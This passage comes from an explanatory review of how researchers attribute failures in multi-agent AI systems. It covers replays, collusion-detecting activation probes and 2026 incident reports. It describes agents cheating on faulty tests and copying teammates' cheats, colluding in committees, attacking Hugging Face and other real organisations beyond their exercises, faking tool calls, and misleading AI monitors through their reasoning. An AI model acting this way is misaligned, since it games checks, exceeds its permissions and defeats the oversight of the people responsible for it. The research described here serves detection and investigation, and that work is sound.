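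A suspicion counted as confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeeded. It counted as refuted if the team carried out the change in at least two replays but got no closer to the answer. Of the 234 suspicions tested over three sets of tasks, 49 were confirmed and 46 refuted, so those with a clear result were wrong about as often as they were right. Another 16 led to partial progress. The remaining 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the new instruction.

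In one refuted case, the system's hypothesis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. In several inconclusive cases, the browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page, or couldn't read PDFs. Choosing a decisive step would not by itself have revealed the missing tool. After the researchers fixed both problems, the system could repair three of the inconclusive runs.

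A successful replay has two other possible explanations. The team may succeed by luck, so an investigator should also replay the run with nothing changed. The new instruction may also help the team work around a mistake that the original instruction did not cause. Telling the checker to look up where the parliament sat before reunification would probably make the Berlin run succeed, even if nobody could have expected the planner to include that instruction.

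Replay also requires saved states. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs because messages alone are not enough to restore a browser or an agent's memory to an earlier point, so they ran the tasks again and collected new failures.

### Whether there is one decisive step

All these scores rely on the assumption that a run has one right answer. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own error. In five, two agents shared the fault, as when the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a button that did not exist and the agent clicked on something unrelated. In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53 per cent of the clear cases and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones.

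In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the marked steps, and 56.1 per cent had a mark from just one expert. One expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another might accept a program as the first step.

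They conclude that earlier low scores came from the benchmarks and not from the models. Their own results support only part of this. They tested how well models could rank steps by the number of experts who had marked each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 out of 1 on automatically built teams, where random ranking scores 0.31. On the hand-built team it scored 0.44, which is above the 0.13 for random ranking but well short of a perfect score. The large gain from GPT-4o to Opus 5 on the old labels also suggests that the older model's ability was part of the problem. The prompts contributed too. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's step score on the hand-built team from 6 to 24 per cent by numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance in the prompt.

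Disagreement between experts doesn't prove that a run has no decisive step, because some of them may be wrong about what would have happened. Replaying the run could settle whether they are. Suppose an investigator continues the Berlin run 20 times from just after each step and records how often the final answer is right. The invented figures below are for two teams that produced the same trace.

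| Continued from just after | Checker has a search tool | Checker sees only the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, the search results | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Step 4, the false report | 0.80 | 0 |
| Step 5, the draft | 0.80 | 0 |
| Step 6, the approval | 0 | 0 |

In the first team, the checker usually catches the error, so the decisive step is step 6, where the chance of success drops sharply if the checker misses it. In the second, the decisive step is step 4, because the run is bound to fail once the researcher reports "Berlin". A reader could not see this difference in a trace that left out what the checker had to work with.

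Replays can't remove every ambiguity. In the first team, correcting either step 4 or step 6 would save the answer, so both errors are decisive by Who&When's definition, which keeps the earlier one by convention. The opposite problem arises when no single correction is enough. If the planner would have written "Berlin" from its own memory whatever the researcher reported, and the checker would have approved it, correcting the researcher wouldn't change the answer. In such cases, Wang and colleagues choose the error whose correction reduces the failure most. In their example, a team had to find the character missing from a short program. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, the orchestrator passed them on, and a third agent invented a solution. Wang and colleagues blame the invented solution because correcting it helped most.

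The objection therefore holds for many runs, but not all. When errors combine, an accurate result lists the repairs that work and how often each one succeeds. Shapley shares can divide the blame among the agents, but the owner can't tell from them which repair to make.

### Feature scores and rubric checks on runs

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that methods such as SHAP and LIME, which explain single predictions, cannot reliably diagnose failures in agent runs, and that checking traces against a rubric can. However, their experiment did not compare the two approaches inside an agent.

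The only models they applied SHAP and LIME to directly were simple classifiers that sorted job adverts into IT and other jobs. For agents, they used 50 runs of an airline customer-service task. GPT-5 read each trace and marked whether the agent had broken each of six rules, such as keeping track of the booking's state or choosing suitable tools. They then fitted a logistic regression, a small formula that predicted whether a run succeeded from its six marks, and computed SHAP scores for that formula.

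SHAP therefore explained which marks the formula relied on. It had no access to the agent's prompts, messages or tool results, so it could not have identified a faulty step. A fairer test would score the inputs of individual steps, such as the two search results at step 4, and compare those scores with the results of replays.

The rubric was not tested this way either, because the runs had no labels for the step that went wrong. The main finding is a correlation. The agent lost track of the state in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. These percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes. With six rules and 50 runs, a difference this large could also be due to chance. A second set of 33 web tasks had only two successes, too few to tell which broken rules are associated with failure.

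All the agents in these experiments worked alone. The rubric is still useful for describing a run, since it can flag a booking the agent got wrong halfway through. A replay is needed to test whether that mistake caused the failure.

### Randomising what agents see

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, run in November 2026 with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads among agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The only way to pass was a cheat that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

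In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Vaid changed one thing at a time, such as the label or a line in the instructions. When agents are randomly assigned to versions, a difference in their behaviour that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone, and in 33 per cent of cases in the first round in a team, before the record contained anything. The increase appears to come from a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Single agents who got that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Someone reading only the traces could easily have attributed the increase to teamwork.

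Seeing a cheat had a large effect as well. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Such rates also say something about individual agents. If $p_1$ is the rate with the cheat in view and $p_0$ the rate without it, then among the agents who cheated after seeing it,

$$\text{share who would not have cheated otherwise}\ \ge\ \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

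Of 100 Luna agents shown the teammate's cheat, 96 would cheat, and at most 44 of them would have cheated without seeing it. Seeing it therefore caused at least 52 of the 96, or 54 per cent, to cheat. For GPT-4.1 the figure is at least 90 per cent. An investigator with only one GPT-4.1 run could be fairly confident that the teammate's cheat mattered, but with Luna the odds would be closer to even unless a replay gave more evidence.

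Vaid considers two reasons for the copying. Agents may take the label as permission, or the teammate's code may simply show them how to pass. Agents often wrote that the cheat had been accepted before, but a chain of thought can leave out the real cause, so Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed the label. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so permission evidently matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, and in another experiment, removing the labels only reduced copying from 81 to 74 of 84 agents. Both reasons seem to contribute.

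A reviewer can reject almost every cheat and still leave the bad examples where other agents will find them. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents who saw them cheated too.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning in the team chat and to 2 with two warnings. After a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

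Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Three rounds after the cheat appeared, 30 per cent of agents were cheating, compared with 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time and the others 2 per cent. This is weaker evidence of cause than the warnings comparison, because the experiment controlled the warnings, whereas after the start the spread of cheating determined who had a cheating neighbour.

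Cheating did not always carry over from one problem to the next. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

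All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and much of the detail comes from a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another group found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

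## Experiments that read internal states across several agents

Replaying the Berlin run could show which repairs would have corrected the answer, but not whether the researcher and the checker were working together to mislead the user. Researchers call it collusion when agents coordinate on a result that the system's operator would not accept. Each message in the trace may look harmless by itself, so some researchers look for collusion in the agents' activations instead. They run a probe on every agent, which requires access to every agent's model, and combine the scores into one judgement about the group.

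### Combining the scores

Suppose a probe scores five agents, and the scores of honest agents are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One rule raises an alarm if the highest score is above 2.88, and another if the average is above 1.04. Each rule gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of honest groups. The table shows how often each would detect two kinds of collusion.

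| Colluding agents | Rise in each colluder's score | Detected by the highest score | Detected by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 3.0 | 80% | 64% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.5 | 30% | 64% |

The scores rise by 6 in total in both cases, so the average works equally well in each. The highest score works better when a few agents stand out clearly, and worse when many stand out slightly.

In this example, no rule is best against every group. If only agents 1 and 2 could be colluding, the best rule would add their scores and ignore the rest, whereas if only agents 3 and 4 could be colluding, it would ignore agents 1 and 2. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) know of no proof that a single best test exists for the general problem of detecting an unknown group, and they think it unlikely that one does.

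Their statistical framework, HELIOS, includes a compromise called the generalised likelihood ratio, which tries every possible group and keeps the one that fits the scores best. With normal scores, this means choosing the group $C$ of $k$ agents, out of $n$, that scores higher than the rest and has the largest value of

$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\bigl(\bar s_C-\bar s_{\text{rest}}\bigr)^2$$

where $\bar s_C$ is the group's average score and $\bar s_{\text{rest}}$ is the average of the others. If the five scores are 2.4, 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and −0.2, the top two agents get 3.0, the top three get 5.2 and the top four get 2.8. The rule therefore suspects the first three. In their main experiments, however, Rose and colleagues used a simpler version that assumes exactly two colluders among four agents.

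Long runs create another difficulty. An investigator who applied a 1 per cent test after each of 50 independent rounds would get at least one false alarm from about 40 per cent of honest teams. HELIOS deals with this by multiplying the evidence from successive rounds. In the simplest case, with independent rounds,

$$W_t=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\frac{p_1(s_u)}{p_0(s_u)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the round's scores with and without collusion. If the team is honest and $p_0$ is accurate, the chance that $W_t$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the run. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this on agents.

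### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues first published their benchmark, NARCBench, in April 2026 and have since revised it. They tested four open-weight models with 20 to 70 billion weights. The training part has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents discusses a choice and votes, for example on which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusion runs, two agents are told to push for the worse option. Rose and colleagues discarded the runs in which the pair did not collude, which left 36. They trained the probe to tell the colluders from the honest agents in those runs.

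They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to six other kinds of teamwork, including code review and news writing, and to 20 games of blackjack in which one player secretly told another how favourable the cards were. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing collusion runs from honest ones with three of their five ways of combining the agents' data. The third measures how similar the agents' activations are and doesn't use the probe's scores.

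| Model | Six tasks: highest score | Six tasks: top two minus the rest | Six tasks: similarity | Blackjack: highest score | Blackjack: top two minus the rest | Blackjack: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

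For every model, the best of the five methods scored 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack and between 0.72 and 0.93 on the other tasks. The figures for GPT-OSS cover only three of the six tasks, because it produced no usable collusion runs on the other three. No method was best on every task and model, as the theory suggests. For GPT-OSS on blackjack, the rule that compares the top two agents with the rest did worse than guessing, while the similarity method was almost perfect.

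When Rose and colleagues put two colluders in a larger team of eight Qwen agents, the highest score fell to 0.51 on the six tasks, though blackjack remained easy.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama, the best method caught only 38 per cent of the collusion on the six tasks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That figure is rough, because with at most 36 honest runs, a 1 per cent limit allowed no false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe for false statements by single agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 57 per cent of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent and 19 per cent at 1 per cent.

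In the blackjack games, reading the transcripts worked less well than the probe unless the reader knew what to look for. When Claude Sonnet 5 was given examples from the committee discussions, which the probe had also learned from, it caught 11 of the 20 collusion runs without a false alarm. It caught all 20 when the examples came from blackjack.

Rose and colleagues also tested collusion that nobody had instructed. They used another research group's set-up, in which two agents review each other's work but a software fault cuts their messages too short for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by approving the work anyway. A classifier that read both agents' activations together reached an AUROC of 0.73, the similarity method reached 0.64, and the three methods based only on probe scores were at about 0.5. A second test, modelled on the 2026 break-in at Hugging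 Face, produced only four positive cases, too few to support a conclusion.

Some of the 229 rounds may not have been collusion. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may simply have judged badly. Their preferred definition of collusion requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. Checking this takes a replay, so they used a weaker definition that requires only communication and harmful actions.

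### Instruction or decision

Every colluding agent in NARCBench's training data had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, regardless of whether the agent had decided to follow it.

Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording of the scenarios and keeping the instruction out of the last prompt before each vote. But the instruction was still at the start of the colluders' input, and attention can carry information from there to the activations the probe reads. They also checked that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents. Neither half had the instruction, so this check could not show whether the main probe was detecting it.

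Mohsin and Rahman (November 2026) tested this directly in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*. They reused NARCBench's committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, and added several kinds of agents that resemble colluders. The most important were the refusers, which received the same instruction as the colluders plus a note that they had decided not to follow it. Almost all of them refused in their private messages.

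A probe trained with the published NARCBench recipe could not tell agents that colluded from agents that refused. Its AUROC was 0.46, about what guessing would give. It did little better, at 0.60, in telling colluding agents from honest agents that also had a private instruction and a private channel.

The same problem affected AcMAS, a detector that works without a probe. To build it, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, averaged the activations of agents in normal runs and measured how far each new activation $h_i$ was from that average $\mu$:

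$$\delta_i=1-\cos(h_i,\mu)$$

AcMAS judges each agent separately, counting it as compromised if its $\delta_i$ is above 0.12, and doesn't score the group as a whole. Over five sets of tests covering three kinds of attack, it achieved an F1 of 0.94 when the agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.93 when they worked at their own pace. But the attacks planted misleading text in the agents' prompts, tool results or memories, so an unusual activation could reflect that text whether or not the agent acted on it.

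Xu and colleagues had not released their code, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step. Their version flagged 88 per cent of the agents that colluded and 85 per cent of those that refused to, compared with 19 per cent of ordinary honest agents, so it mostly detected which agents had been told to collude. This is strong evidence about the method, though the original might behave somewhat differently.

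### What each comparison can show

Mohsin and Rahman trained a better probe by including refusers and other lookalikes among the negative examples. Before the vote, it caught 86 per cent of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra note, so the probe could still succeed by detecting the instruction and the absence of the note.

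To work out what a probe has detected, Mohsin and Rahman list every difference between the two groups being compared. They call each comparison a contrast. A probe's success can be attributed to one difference only if the groups differ in nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result. In the original NARCBench contrast, the groups differ in the instruction, the goal and the decision to act, so any of the three could explain a high score. The table lists four other contrasts, with the AUROC of the better probe and of a second probe trained on agents' own choices.

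| Groups compared | What differs | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal and decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same agents, with the instruction and private messages removed | What the agents wrote in public | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose: those that joined and those that refused | Decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
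| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights and agents trained on honest replies | Weights, goal and decision | 0.995 | 0.93 |

For the second row, Mohsin and Rahman ran the same public messages through the model again without the instruction. The better probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61, which suggests it had relied mainly on the instruction and the note. Repeating the test on code review and on two other models gave scores of 0.75 to 0.80, so the size of the fall varies. Removing text also makes the input unlike the probe's training data, which could lower the score by itself.

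Another result doesn't have this problem. In some runs, agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the colluders' option. The better probe flagged 59 per cent of these runs, compared with 90 per cent of the runs in which the colluders acted.

The probe trained on free choices was designed to avoid relying on the instruction. All the agents in its training data had the same prompt, which told them they could decide whether to go along with the plan. The probe scored 0.98 on new scenarios, but part of that may come from the agents' private replies, which were in the input and often stated the decision. Without the instruction and the private messages, it scored 0.73 in separating colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman take this as evidence that the activations contain the decision. The evidence is modest, because colluders and refusers also wrote different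 public messages, in which a colluder may argue for its option.

This probe is a much weaker alarm than the other one. The best version detected 45 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not help.

For the last row of the table, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction in a different way, by fine-tuning two copies of the model. They trained one on the replies of colluders that had acted, leaving out the instruction, and the other on the replies of agents that had coordinated in private for an honest reason. In new scenarios with the same honest prompt for every agent, the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96 per cent of the time in a pilot, and the second never did. The better probe separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995. It still reached 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the option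 in public, so its accuracy did not depend only on the public argument.

The probe can therefore respond to more than an instruction, but it may not be detecting a goal. Fine-tuning on colluders' replies could leave a trace of their style in the weights, and the probe might detect that instead. The test also covered only ten scenarios. At the alarm threshold from the earlier experiments, the probe flagged every run with the collusive copy, but also 21 per cent of runs with the honest copy and 28 per cent with the original model. An operator would have to set a new threshold before using the probe.

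Mohsin and Rahman also changed the activations directly. When they erased the direction that the probe reads as colluders were writing, the colluders' success rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent. Erasing a random direction did not lower it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probe mostly detects a goal that the agent holds and has not refused. This would fit the results from fine-tuning and from agents that received the instruction but did not act, though the researchers have not tested it directly.

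It is still unknown whether these results apply to collusion that arises by itself. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on runs released by the group whose set-up Rose and colleagues had used. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89 on the same runs, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. In the runs that Rose and colleagues generated, an AI judge found reasoning that openly discussed collusion in only 2 of the 229 positive rounds, so the two sets of runs are not equivalent.

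### Interpreting the score of any probe

Other differences between groups can also produce high scores. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on each agent's message length, number of messages and place in the speaking order, along with the size of the committee. It distinguished colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883 without using the messages' wording or any activations. It scored 0.542 when distinguishing colluders from refusers. After the vote, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached 0.990 on successful attempts, because those votes made the attempts successful.

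Probes for deception in single models have the same weakness. A common recipe, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), pairs the same factual statement with either an honest or a dishonest system prompt and trains the probe to predict which prompt the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how often such a label matches what the model does. Suppose the two prompts are equally common, and in situations that give the model a reason to lie, it does so at a rate of $d_h$ under the honest prompt and $d_d$ under the dishonest one. The label then correctly shows whether the model lied in a share

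$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-d_h)+d_d\bigr]$$

of cases. If the model lies 5 per cent of the time under the honest prompt and 60 per cent under the dishonest one, the share is 77.5 per cent. If it always obeys, the share is 100 per cent, and no test on those examples can distinguish a probe that detects lies from one that detects the prompt. When the paper tested such probes on a model's own answers in a game, they did not consistently rank lies above honest answers.

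A better test keeps the prompt the same and lets the behaviour vary. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten. It adds a hint that favours a different answer, then samples up to 16 replies to each hinted prompt to get both the original answer and the hinted one. The test treats the model's consistent original answer as its belief, so it counts a switch to the hinted answer as deceptive. This is reasonable only if the hint did not change that belief.

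An investigator could make the same mistake with the Berlin run. To find out whether the checker had approved the draft carelessly, they might train a probe to distinguish checkers told to skim from checkers told to read closely. The probe could reach an AUROC near 1 and still miss carelessness in the Berlin checker, which nobody had told to skim. It would be better to give all the checkers the same prompt and the same false drafts, run each draft many times, and compare the runs that approved it with those that rejected it.

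## Case reports of real incidents and how they were explained

Investigators of a real incident have to work with whatever records and models are left, and can't choose the prompts or comparison groups. In the summer of 2026, agents in several tests of hacking skill went beyond their exercises and acted against real companies and people. OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a group of outside researchers then tried to explain why.

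### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators had to work out why the agents attacked a company outside their task, why so many joined, and whether they tried to hide what they did.

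Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list what they had to work with:

- about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought
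- about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, at an estimated cost of $400,000.

They could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so they could not replay those agents' decisions. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they noted any removal important to their conclusions.

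Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives from what the agents wrote. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every motive the agents expressed. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the program that would grade their work, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. It labeled information about the grading program as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two main motives are often hard to tell apart.

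The written reasoning also revealed a false belief that would have been hard to guess from the agents' actions. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents had found another way to produce the answers, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in their answers. Many instead attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the supposed grader.

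This explains the group's aim better than its members' individual choices. The investigators studied only agents that had used the message board, and over 90 per cent of the 533 that were active during the main attack took part, which left few non-participants for comparison. An interest in the grader may have been just as common among those who declined. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

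### Altered records and an unreliable analyst

Some of these agents had tampered with their own traces, which investigators normally treat as a record of what happened. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that the agents had faked. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, though more careful ones would have been harder to detect. In their reasoning, the agents connected the tampering with fooling the automated grader and very rarely mentioned hiding anything from people.

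An earlier scan for deception had missed the faked tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found them on their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied far more data. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. These covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check that this set was nearly complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found it for 99 messages, so the true share of messages with a matching transcript is very probably above 95 per cent.

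Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made errors the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

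Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, none about the effect of training. One researcher told them that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's instructions, but checking this was out of scope. The full investigation METR wants would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

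### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The search missed a group of runs that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among those runs while collecting records for METR.

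Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent.
2. Claude reviewed the selected transcripts for harmful behaviour.

The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is only moderately reassuring, because a search that misses one such incident in five would still find all four 41 per cent of the time ($0.8^4$), assuming each detection is independent. All four incidents also came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would work on other kinds of incident. The first stage would also miss any harmful behaviour that left no sign of internet access.

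### Testing what the models said they believed

In all four incidents, the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July, Anthropic explained the attacks mainly as operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks Claude's writing did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

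For the new assessment, researchers closely examined the first three incidents. They read the models' chains of thought and activations, and interrupted the transcripts to ask the models questions. They also edited the transcripts and let the models continue, much as an investigator could replay step 4 of the Berlin run with a different search result. The table shows how the edits affected each model.

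| Model | What it wrote about the target | Edit with little effect | Edit with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | A record showing that the business was years old: the model engaged the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% | A notice that access was not permitted: 23% |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A neutral sentence at the start of its reasoning: it backed off in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% | A statement there that the target was real: 100% |
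| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Signs that the internet was real: it continued about as often | An explicit statement that the host was real: it stopped using the original route in every replay |

The results for Opus 4.7 fit what the model wrote. It already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence made no difference. It also assumed that it had permission, and its behaviour changed when the researchers challenged that assumption. Its answers to questions were less stable. It said yes in 75 per cent of answers when asked whether it had permission. When the researchers then asked who had given the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that the permission did not extend that far.

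The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Someone reading only the transcript might conclude that it would reliably stop at that point. But when the researchers replayed the next ten actions many times, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, and never if they had replaced the name with an invented one. The name mattered, but the model was also lucky to stop when it did. If every further block of ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the chance that it would have stopped within $k$ blocks would be

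$$1-(1-0.055)^k$$

which is about 49 per cent after 120 actions and 90 per cent after 410. If the decisions are closely correlated, however, a run that continues once may never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The case that worries Anthropic most involves Mythos 5, which put harmful code on a public software repository and later entered a security company's database, while writing that the internet around it was simulated. The researchers replayed the run from the point where it was about to commit to this plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When it was told explicitly that the host was real, it did not use the original route, though in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

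Anthropic also thinks that the model read the evidence in a biased way. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result without its context, judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, because the copies had to answer a direct question and had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. Other results are harder to excuse. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

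The model's own recent activity also seems to have mattered. A reminder to stay within the task made the model stop in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts the models had not stated. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in sentences. The template lens (T-lens) measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

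When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the T-lens detected words of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. The NLA gave some sign that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called it simulated. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

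The word "real" in a description could also come from the NLA rather than the activation. The half of the NLA that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the model, and copies of Mythos 5 usually judged the tool results to be real when shown them out of context.

The tools also picked up what looked like rationalisation. The researchers asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 210 answers it said it would not, but carried on anyway. The NLA showed repeated signs of rationalisation in 10 of these. The researchers found no reliable sign in answers where the model chose to stop, but there may have been only 15 of those. Even if the signs were equally common in both groups, a sample of 15 would contain none about half the time.

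Anthropic trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the other methods, because researchers have the most experience with them. But written reasoning can mislead an AI that reads it. In Anthropic's own test, an AI monitor that read the whole Mythos 5 transcript flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning had persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50 per cent when it read the transcript without the chain of thought. An AI that reads transcripts for an investigation, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for METR, could be misled in the same way.

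### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic could also examine how it had trained the models, and it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and in 2.0 per cent late in reinforcement learning. The rate would probably have risen if the training had been rewarding biased reasoning.

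The best evidence about training comes from an experiment in which Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more exercises in appropriate boundaries. In some of these exercises, the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only if it accepts this. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

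Anthropic had tried a few early exercises of this kind in a version of Mythos 5, but released a version without them, partly because employees found the released version more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. The experiment shows that such training can reduce the bias, but not where the bias came from, and its exercises were more varied than the ones Anthropic had left out.

### Two explanations of the same British test

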